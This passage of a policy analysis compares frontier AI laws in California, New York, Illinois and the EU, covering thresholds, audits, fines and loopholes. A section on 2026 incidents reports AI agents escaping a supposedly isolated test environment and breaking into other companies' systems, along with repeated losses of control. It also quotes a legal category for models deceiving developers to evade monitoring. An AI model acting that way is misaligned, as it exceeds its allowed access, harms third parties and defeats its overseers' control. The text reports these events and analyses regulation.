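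This presumption is much weaker than the one about compute, because a developer that signs up its ten-thousandth business customer doesn't have to tell anyone. Its duties begin only if the Commission designates the model and informs the developer.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can designate a model for its popularity alone. The Act lets it designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which suggests that it can. But the definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and the developer of a popular model with modest capabilities would surely argue that its model has none.

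The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, relies on reach directly. A service with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, gets greater scrutiny, as Bommasani and colleagues note. That is 4,500 times the AI Act's figure of 10,000, but the AI Act counts business users, and a bank that builds a model into its app is one business user however many customers it has. The two thresholds would represent the same reach if each business user served 4,500 people.

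A platform can count its users because they all come to its servers. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can do the same, but one that publishes the model's parameters often doesn't know who is running them. Bommasani and colleagues think a reach trigger for open models may need some other way to monitor the market.

They also point out that a count available only after release comes too late for some duties. A developer could hardly have followed special rules for its training data if it learned only a year after training that the law covered it. And they warn, from experience with an earlier AI rule in New York, that a law may have little effect when companies alone decide whether it applies to them. A reach trigger based on private customer records would have that problem.

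### Counting derived models

For open-weight models, public data can substitute for customer records. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosts more than two million of them (Hugging Face, 2026). Someone who fine-tunes a shared model can upload the result and name the original as its parent, so researchers can count how many models are derived from each developer's models.

Lambert and Brand did this in *The ATOM Report* (2026) for about 1,500 widely used language models. They excluded derived models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. In February 2026, 69% of new derived models were based on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Meta's models accounted for 11% and Google's for about 10%. Under the simulation's one-third rule, a developer would need at least 23% to count as a hub, so only Alibaba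 would qualify.

Hugging Face's own count from August 2026, which Constellation Research quotes, is less lopsided, probably because it covers every year and not just the latest month. Qwen has 151,448 derived models and Google has 82,506. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000, so all three companies are hubs by this count.

The count of derived models depends heavily on the definition. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen, according to Fortune (2026), about twice Hugging Face's number. Part of the gap may come from loose labels. In mid-2025, about 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, but more than 200,000 carried a Qwen tag, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

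A developer's measured influence also depends on how many generations of modified models are counted. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models. One of IBM's language models had 18 direct children but 146 descendants, because people went on to modify the modified versions. The model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the start-up Black Forest Labs, so counting every type of model can put a small company at the top.

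The leading developers of language models, Alibaba, Google and Meta, each earn far more from online shopping or advertising than SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. But revenue doesn't predict how they rank. Google's parent company and Meta both earn more than Alibaba, yet Alibaba's Qwen has more derived models than Google's and Meta's models combined.

### Wide reach with little compute

Compute is a worse guide than revenue here, because the most downloaded open models are small. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By the formula given earlier for the EU's threshold, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times as many as in the earlier example.

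Six of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026. That was about as many as all the tracked models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. The smallest of these Qwen3 models would need about 2,800 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold.

People like these small models because they are cheap to run and easy to modify, so a compute threshold will almost certainly miss them. Alibaba may well cross the threshold with a larger model, but the EU's extra duties would then apply only to that model. The small ones that thousands of developers build on would still be outside the tier.

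Download counts exaggerate the importance of small models, though. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once and serve a million customers with it. The counts also omit customers who use a model through its developer's servers, as eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* notes.

Data on actual use shows a different leader, DeepSeek. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models produced 31.1% of the text that OpenRouter's customers got from leading open models, and models from the electronics company Xiaomi produced 27.2%. Meta's share had fallen from 37.4% to zero within a year, even though people were still fine-tuning its old models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* also finds that DeepSeek's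 large models are more popular than Alibaba's.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, are wary of OpenRouter because it covers a limited range of models and customers. They prefer cleaned-up download records that count each user at most once a day. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%.

Both were behind an account called lmstudio-community, which had 16.4% of downloads and repackages other people's models to run more efficiently. It and two similar groups together had over 22%. Such groups do very little training, so a compute threshold wouldn't cover them, even though many people get their models from them. By the one-third rule, lmstudio-community and DeepSeek would be the hubs on this measure, and Alibaba would not.

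### Hubs that change

In the simulation, a hub keeps its links for the whole run, but the leading open-model developers have kept theirs for about a year at a time. In January 2024, 58% of new derived language models were based on European models, a lead that Lambert and Brand attribute to the French start-up Mistral. Meta had the largest share later that year, peaking at 44% in August, and Qwen has since taken the lead.

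Both thresholds could have missed Mistral when it had the most influence over what other people built. One of the two models behind its success had 7 billion parameters and would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The company was less than a year old, so it could not have had $500 million in revenue the year before. SB 53 would have left it out completely, and the EU could have covered it only by designation or through a larger model.

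A developer can also stay influential through models it has stopped working on. At the start of 2026, Interconnects reported that Meta's Llama models were still the most downloaded Western ones, although Meta was no longer updating or supporting them. A new duty to test models before release would not affect a model already on thousands of computers.

### Six developers compared

The table compares six developers on three measures. The business ties come from the map by Cen and colleagues, and the other two columns use Lambert and Brand's figures. "At most" marks an upper limit, calculated by subtracting the known developers' figures from the total for their region.

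| | Business ties, 2022–2026 | Share of new derived models, February 2026 | Share of open-model use on OpenRouter, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | about 10% | at most 27% |
| OpenAI | 981 | at most about 5% | at most 27% |
| Meta | between 449 and 771 | 11% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 448 or fewer | 69% | at most 14% |
| DeepSeek | 448 or fewer | at most about 2% | 31% |
| Mistral | 448 or fewer | at most 4% | at most 27% |

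The leading developer depends on the measure. Google leads in business ties, Alibaba in derived models and DeepSeek in use on OpenRouter. Mistral no longer leads on any of these measures.

SB 53's thresholds fit the first column best. Google, OpenAI and Meta all meet the revenue threshold. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported estimates that put OpenAI above the compute threshold and DeepSeek below it. A few months later, DeepSeek was supplying nearly a third of open-model use on OpenRouter, so the compute threshold had missed the leader in the third column.

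The second and third columns make SB 53 look worse than it is because they leave out closed models. Nobody can upload a modified version of a model whose parameters are secret. Anthropic, for example, is among the best-connected companies on the map of business ties but doesn't appear among the open-model developers in Lambert and Brand's study. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research that found closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If those figures are still roughly right, most users are with high-revenue developers of closed models, which a revenue test picks out.

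A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would score close to zero in every column except perhaps the first, where its investors and chip suppliers would appear. If a law relies on other developers imitating the ones it regulates, it might be reasonable to exempt this laboratory, however dangerous its model is.

### Influence over whom?

Premise 1 relies on competitors copying one another, which counts of users or derived models don't measure, even if perfectly accurate. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen is closer to a customer of Alibaba than a rival, and has no particular reason to copy how Alibaba tests its models or handles incidents.

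Laufer and colleagues' study of model family trees gives some indication of what derived models inherit. Models in the same family resemble one another more than random pairs do, at least in their published descriptions. But licences tend to drift from restrictive towards permissive, sometimes against the terms of the original, and documentation tends to get shorter. Although licences and documentation are only a small part of safety, they are among the few precautions that outsiders can track across thousands of developers, and downstream developers do not follow the original developer very closely on either.

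A developer with many derived models could also make them safer through the parameters they inherit. A modified model starts with its parent's parameters, which reflect any training the parent received to refuse dangerous requests. The person who modifies it gets those safeguards without having to imitate the original developer. A law that improved Alibaba's small models could therefore improve many of their descendants, unless fine-tuning removed the safeguards. This is a decent argument for regulating developers with wide reach, but it does not involve competition, and the simulation provides no evidence for it.

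Capacity to cause harm is different again. Suppose that one user in 10 million would try to use a model for a catastrophic attack. The expected number of successful attacks is then

number of users × 1/10,000,000 × the chance that an attempt succeeds

In an invented example, a modest model with 50 million users attracts five attempts to cause harm, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, so the expected number of successes is 0.0005. A far more capable model with only 100,000 users attracts 0.01 attempts on average, but each has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding, so the expected number is 0.001, twice as high. A user threshold would pick the less dangerous model in this case, but it could easily pick the more dangerous one if the second model were less capable.

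Reach matters more directly for ordinary harms that add up over many users, such as bad medical advice or biased hiring tools. It hardly matters for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control before anyone has used it.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. They suggest exempting firms by headcount or revenue to protect start-ups, using test results to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, and counting users to address large-scale disruption. None of the thresholds they discuss measures how much one developer affects its rivals' safety conduct. Building one that does would require recording which companies adopted a given safety practice first, which ones followed, and whether the followers did so because they compete with the leader or for some other reason.

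## Whether the duties make covered developers reliably safe

The simulation's committed developers stay safe whatever they earn, but a legislature can only give real companies duties and reasons to fulfil them.

### What the laws demand

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own safety framework, but it doesn't set a level of safety that the developer's models must meet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards, so a framework that commits the developer to very little can still satisfy the law.

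A developer can also weaken its framework later without needing anyone's approval. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer to publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required yearly independent audits. The March 2026 amendment removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment did give a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, which California's agencies lack.

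The EU AI Act demands more, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the Act's duties are broadly worded and that the details are in the voluntary code of practice.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can order corrections |
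| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

The code's exceptions are fairly wide. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts.

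Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that wants binding federal standards, thinks these laws omit the most important duty. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. ARI is writing about American law, and its claim is correct for all three states. It would be too strong for the EU, where a developer that found a serious risk and did little about it would probably breach Article 55. But it isn't yet clear how much risk reduction the Commission will consider enough.

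A developer's duty to follow its own framework is worth more if the framework is good. CSIS cites a rating by the group SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. It also cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Safety advocates produced both ratings and may grade strictly. Still, the scores suggest that SB 53 mostly turned weak promises into legal obligations.

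### A dispute over one sentence in a framework

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

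Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. But it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive way to measure that ability, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment.

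OpenAI may well have been right about its model, but it wrote the rule, decided what the rule meant and chose the test for whether it applied. A developer in that position can usually interpret its framework to permit the release it wants.

SB 53 also excuses false statements about compliance if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. That seems fair to developers, but it makes an ambiguous framework safer for them to publish than a clear one.

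Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 sets such a low floor. If the floor is that low, even full compliance would be poor evidence that a developer is safe.

### What a yearly audit can show

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028, the first such requirement in American law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date will have 90 days before the requirement applies.

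The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result.

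Suppose a framework commits a developer to testing each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to adding certain safeguards if the model scores above 70. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and added the safeguards. This is useful because outsiders currently have to take the developer's word for both. An auditor would also have had to take a position on the disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework.

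Compliance audits can reward a developer for promising less, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety policy, not whether the policy is strict enough. If a developer promises to add safeguards once a model scores 70 on a test of dangerous capabilities, but models become dangerous at 50, it can pass every audit while releasing dangerous models. A developer that sets the limit at 40 and once forgets a safeguard will get a worse report than one that sets it at 90 and never builds a model that reaches it.

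ARI's proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. It treats the first as a technical job that the government could eventually share with accredited private firms. The second would always remain with the government, which would set minimum standards for frameworks. Without such standards, an auditor can compare a developer's conduct only with the developer's own promises and the Act's general requirements.

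Illinois also lets the developer choose its auditor. An auditor that hopes to be rehired has some reason to be lenient, even if its current fee is guaranteed. ARI would reduce that pressure by paying auditors through a fund run by the regulator and limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one developer. Finding enough auditors may be difficult under either scheme. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack experience with formal audits.

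Yearly audits can also come too late. A developer could release several models between audits, and an auditor who finds a missing safeguard in December can't undo a February release. The audit could still make the developer more careful with its next model.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. It then emerged that AI from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

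OpenAI later told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint against the company, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The figure counts self-reported losses of control, not confirmed attacks.

These events are decent evidence for giving the largest developers the heaviest duties, since all four companies are among the largest. They are also strong evidence against premise 3, because SB 53 had required OpenAI to follow a published framework since January and OpenAI's agents still attacked another company.

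The evidence in favour of targeting large developers is weaker than it looks, because large companies may find and disclose more of their incidents. If large developers detected 80% of their incidents and small ones 10%, a record of 80 incidents at large developers and 10 at small ones would mean that each group had had 100. Even OpenAI noticed the July attack only after Hugging Face did, as Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, stresses. A small laboratory with nobody watching its agents overnight could miss much more.

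The incidents also do not show that the duties are useless. In July, the EU could not yet enforce its rules on model developers, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. Nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without SB 53. The record shows that covered developers are not reliably safe, but the duties may still make them somewhat safer.

SB 53's reporting duty did not help either. None of the July incidents triggered it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers only:

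- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A break-in at another company that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage doesn't fit the first three categories. The fourth is closer, but it requires both an increase in risk and deception of the developer. The Assembly Committee recorded that legislators had narrowed some of these categories in 2025 to cover only incidents that actually caused harm. That makes the duty easier to comply with, but it also excludes many near misses that a regulator could learn from before anyone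 dies.

The EU's code uses a broader definition. According to CSIS, it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one is killed or injured.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It proposed that developers monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request is striking because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

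### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK describes two claims. The first, under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleges among other things that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing. The second alleges that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large.

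The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle be part of such a case, but news reports of the complaint don't mention a breach. There also seems to have been no public lawsuit seeking a penalty under SB 53 itself. After the Midas Project's accusation in February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

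The court has not ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He has a point about the other laboratories, but if they all have the same problem, premise 3 fails for all of them.

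### Fines compared with revenue

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can seek it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and each later one $3 million. Illinois also has maximums of $1 million and $3 million. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

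| Maximum fine | Company with $1 billion in revenue | Company with $40 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 0.1% | 0.0025% |
| New York and Illinois, $3 million for a later violation | 0.3% | 0.0075% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $30 million | $1.2 billion |

The larger company earns $1 million about every 13 minutes. California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations, each fined at the maximum, to match the largest fine the EU could impose.

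Suppose releasing a model a week early, without a required precaution, is worth $40 million to this company. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay were above about 3%.

Judging by the simulation, even the EU's figure may be too low. With the early-race payoffs, an unsafe developer earns 75.6 against a safe rival, and regulators would have to take an average of 24.6 of that, about a third, to make safe conduct more profitable. Against an unsafe rival, they would have to take 36.45 out of 38.25. Most of those payoffs come from a single prize, so smaller penalties should be enough for real companies. But a fine of 0.0025% of revenue is far too small in either case.

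SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that neglects its lighter duties.

Defenders of these laws can reply that large developers fear other consequences more than fines. A company can lose customers and staff after a scandal, and a court can order it to change how it works. In its suit, California seeks civil penalties of only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and either could cost far more.

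Transparency duties can make such suits easier to win. Once a developer has published a detailed account of its precautions, prosecutors and employees can compare it with what the company did. SB 53 protects employees who report violations and leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI laboratories, and a coalition of 15 state attorneys general is seeking information from OpenAI, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

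This is a good reply, but all of these pressures depend on outsiders finding out what happened. Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent and has cooperated. If a state with subpoena powers is still unsure after four months, customers are unlikely to know enough to punish a careless developer. Lawsuits and scandals also tend to come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

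### Pauses, and promises that depend on rivals

The Next Web reports that after the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies accepted some delay for safety without a safety law requiring it.

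Anthropic had already held back a model that April, giving Mythos only to a limited set of vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security vulnerabilities. CSIS approves of the decision but notes that it depended entirely on the developer's disposition, and that another company might have released the model.

CSIS adds that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to hold Mythos back. By June, this was no longer quite true, because the federal government had used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos. ARI says such interventions amount to a licensing scheme whose criteria the government has not specified. They can restrain a developer, but a company can't plan its precautions around unknown criteria.

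Competition can also change a developer's disposition. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A respectable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone does nothing about the danger from its rivals.

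But a promise with that condition is very different from the simulation's unconditional commitment. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one could have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race, no developer would have such a lead, so none would have to pause, even though the temptation to skip precautions is strongest then.

A Google DeepMind employee made a similar point about OpenAI's pause in an interview that The Next Web quotes. The employee said that only the leaders are in a position to ease off, and asked whether anyone thought Elon Musk's company xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

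SB 53 would let a developer write the same condition into its legally required framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons. A law that required every close competitor to pause in the same circumstances would make the condition unnecessary, but only if the law covered every equally capable developer.

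## Developers that avoid the threshold or were never under it

Premise 4 is that developers the law doesn't cover cannot cause harm comparable to what covered developers could cause. It would be false if a capable company could deliberately stay below a threshold, or if capable developers were below it anyway. Lawmakers can address avoidance fairly well, but they can do much less about a capable developer that no threshold ever covered.

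### Splitting a company or its budget

Suppose a law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. A developer that spends $1.6 billion could set up a sister company and have each company spend $800 million. Laws usually prevent this by counting related companies together. SB 53 does so for revenue by including affiliates, so a developer can't avoid the revenue threshold by moving its sales to a subsidiary.

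Ball and Ramakrishnan point to older versions of the same remedy. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners ("piercing the corporate veil"). Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat several companies as one employer, and banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control.

Compute is harder to add up, because one company can continue training a model that another started. Company A might train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and pass it to company B, which adds 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although neither company has used 10^26 on its own. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose treating companies that formally collaborate on a model as a single developer, so A's and B's compute would be counted together if they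 had a contract.

If A publishes the half-trained model and B downloads it, there may be no contract between them to find. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave the compute used to train other people's open models out of their own count, partly because nobody can reliably trace it. They suggest that developers should still count the compute for their own recent releases, for example those from the previous six months. This would stop A from resetting its count by publishing a half-trained model and then resuming training, but B's count would still start from zero.

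### Deciding what counts

A developer can also stay under a threshold by counting only part of its training compute. Suppose it trains four versions of a model, three with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each and a final one with 8 × 10^25, and releases only the last. It is below California's threshold of 10^26 if it counts just the released version, but the whole project used 1.4 × 10^26.

Casper and colleagues would count the whole project, including discarded versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended excluding discarded branches. The EU's rule is in between, since it counts discarded data but not failed experiments.

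Counting everything is harder to game, but the total is a poorer measure of the finished model's capability. A laboratory that runs many cautious experiments could cross the threshold with a weaker model than that of a laboratory that succeeds on its first attempt. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain ambiguous, such as basic research that feeds into several models. They propose that developers file an itemised account that an auditor can check.

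The same choice arises when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop directly. Casper and colleagues cite this figure as misleadingly low because it left out the cost of a stronger "teacher" model. The EU's compute count also leaves out the teacher's training. In the earlier example of distillation, adding the teacher's training compute would raise the total from 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^26, above both the EU's and California's thresholds.

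This trick works less well against SB 53, because a company that trains a teacher model above 10^26 FLOP has already become a frontier developer, whatever it does next. The smaller model might escape the duties that apply to each new frontier model, but a large developer would still need a safety framework.

Casper and colleagues also recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to bring a developer under the law. Avoiding one trigger tends to push a developer towards the other. A developer could keep its compute down by paying people to write training data, which is expensive but takes almost no computation, or keep its costs down by having a model generate the data, which uses more compute.

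One of the exemptions Casper and colleagues propose could create a new loophole. They would not count work toward the threshold if it is done purely to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, so that a developer isn't penalised for being careful. But training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a developer near the threshold would be tempted to call all of it safety work. They would require a written justification, but this helps only if someone competent reads it.

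### Would anyone notice?

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the legal tests for related companies to work even better in AI than elsewhere. Few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so a bad-faith attempt to evade the law would be particularly obvious.

This reply is convincing about a famous company splitting itself up, but less convincing about how developers count compute, because nobody outside a laboratory can see how many training runs it discarded. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves warn that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below a compute threshold, and that regulators might respond with burdensome investigations. Their reply therefore supports company-based triggers better than it supports the compute triggers now in force.

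The spyware industry gives some reason to doubt even the reply about corporate splits. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) draws on a map of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, which shows vendors systematically setting up subsidiaries across borders to get around restrictions. After export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, it used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers. Cross-border investment also made it hard to trace the vendors' ultimate owners. But an AI developer that wants millions of customers usually can't be obscure in the way spyware vendors prefer to be.

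Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will stop just short of 10^26 FLOP or organise their operations to stay under $500 million in revenue. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, likewise expects that developers may optimise their models to stay below compute thresholds. These are predictions, but there is good evidence that companies in other industries behave similarly.

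Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found an unusually large number just below 50 employees, followed by a sharp drop. They estimated that the cost of the rules to firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

A firm with 49 employees can avoid those costs by not hiring one more person. Staying just under a compute threshold could be as easy. A developer that planned a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could stop 5% early and lose very little capability. But this kind of avoidance is fairly harmless, because the developer was close to the threshold anyway, and any threshold will have models of almost equal ability on either side.

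Revenue is different because it would make no sense for a growing company to turn away hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid publishing a safety framework. It might, however, move a large sale from December to January, as far as accounting rules allow, to delay SB 53's heavier duties by a year.

Only a handful of AI companies are near any threshold, which is too few for the French test, so a regulator would have to look at each case.

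### Where the leading open models fall

Many of the strongest developers that the American laws don't cover have no need to avoid the threshold. Several publish their models' parameters, and they often release enough technical detail for others to estimate the training compute.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's latest main series, says that the larger model, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier (6 × active parameters × tokens), its training compute was about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

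Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released the parameters of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026 (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026), so training it on about 16 trillion tokens would take it past 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot trained its predecessor, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

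GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses between 40 and 55 billion parameters per token, judging by a comparison in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The table assumes that K3 and GLM-5.2 trained on as much text as V4-Pro, so their figures are rough illustrations.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute | Against the EU's 10^25 | Against California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
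| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Probably below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Borderline | Below |
| GLM-5.2 | 40–55 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 0.8–1.1 × 10^25 | Borderline | Below |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

These figures leave out all compute used after pre-training. That compute could easily bring V4-Pro to the EU's threshold, which is only another 3 × 10^23 FLOP away. DeepSeek would reach it by generating and training on about 760 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, or 2.3% of the pre-training total.

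DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then distilled the specialists into one final model. If the Commission treated those specialists as "parents" under its counting rules, it would leave the compute used to train them out of the final model's total.

A single model, V4-Pro, at 3% below the threshold is not evidence that DeepSeek was avoiding it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's previous main model, V3.2, used 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company whose training runs were growing would have come near 10^25 sooner or later. If DeepSeek was aiming to stay below the threshold, it left itself very little room for further training.

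None of the four models looks likely to reach California's threshold. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach it, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro used. Unless these developers have trained something much larger, they are not frontier developers under SB 53, and even its lighter duties don't apply to them.

SB 53's revenue test would then make no difference unless California lowered its compute threshold to 10^25. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reports that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. If it kept doubling, it would reach $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, so the heavier duties would begin in 2029. Investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, so it can afford a safety framework, but the revenue test would excuse it from one for years.

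Alibaba, by contrast, passes the revenue test many times over, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate for its closed Qwen3-Max model is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold of 10^26. Compute is an awkward guide even among American companies. Epoch AI speculatively estimates 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and only 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Brookings says that no current model passes 10^26, which conflicts with the estimate for Grok 4. Even if GPT-5 is below the threshold, OpenAI would be a frontier developer if any of its other models is above it.

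### Reaching a foreign developer

Even a lower threshold might not help an American state much against a company in Beijing. A state court generally can't hear a case against a foreign company unless the company has some connection to the state, such as sales to its residents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says the model is available through the company's website and as a paid service for other businesses. If Californians are among the customers, California would have a reasonable argument that its courts can hear a case.

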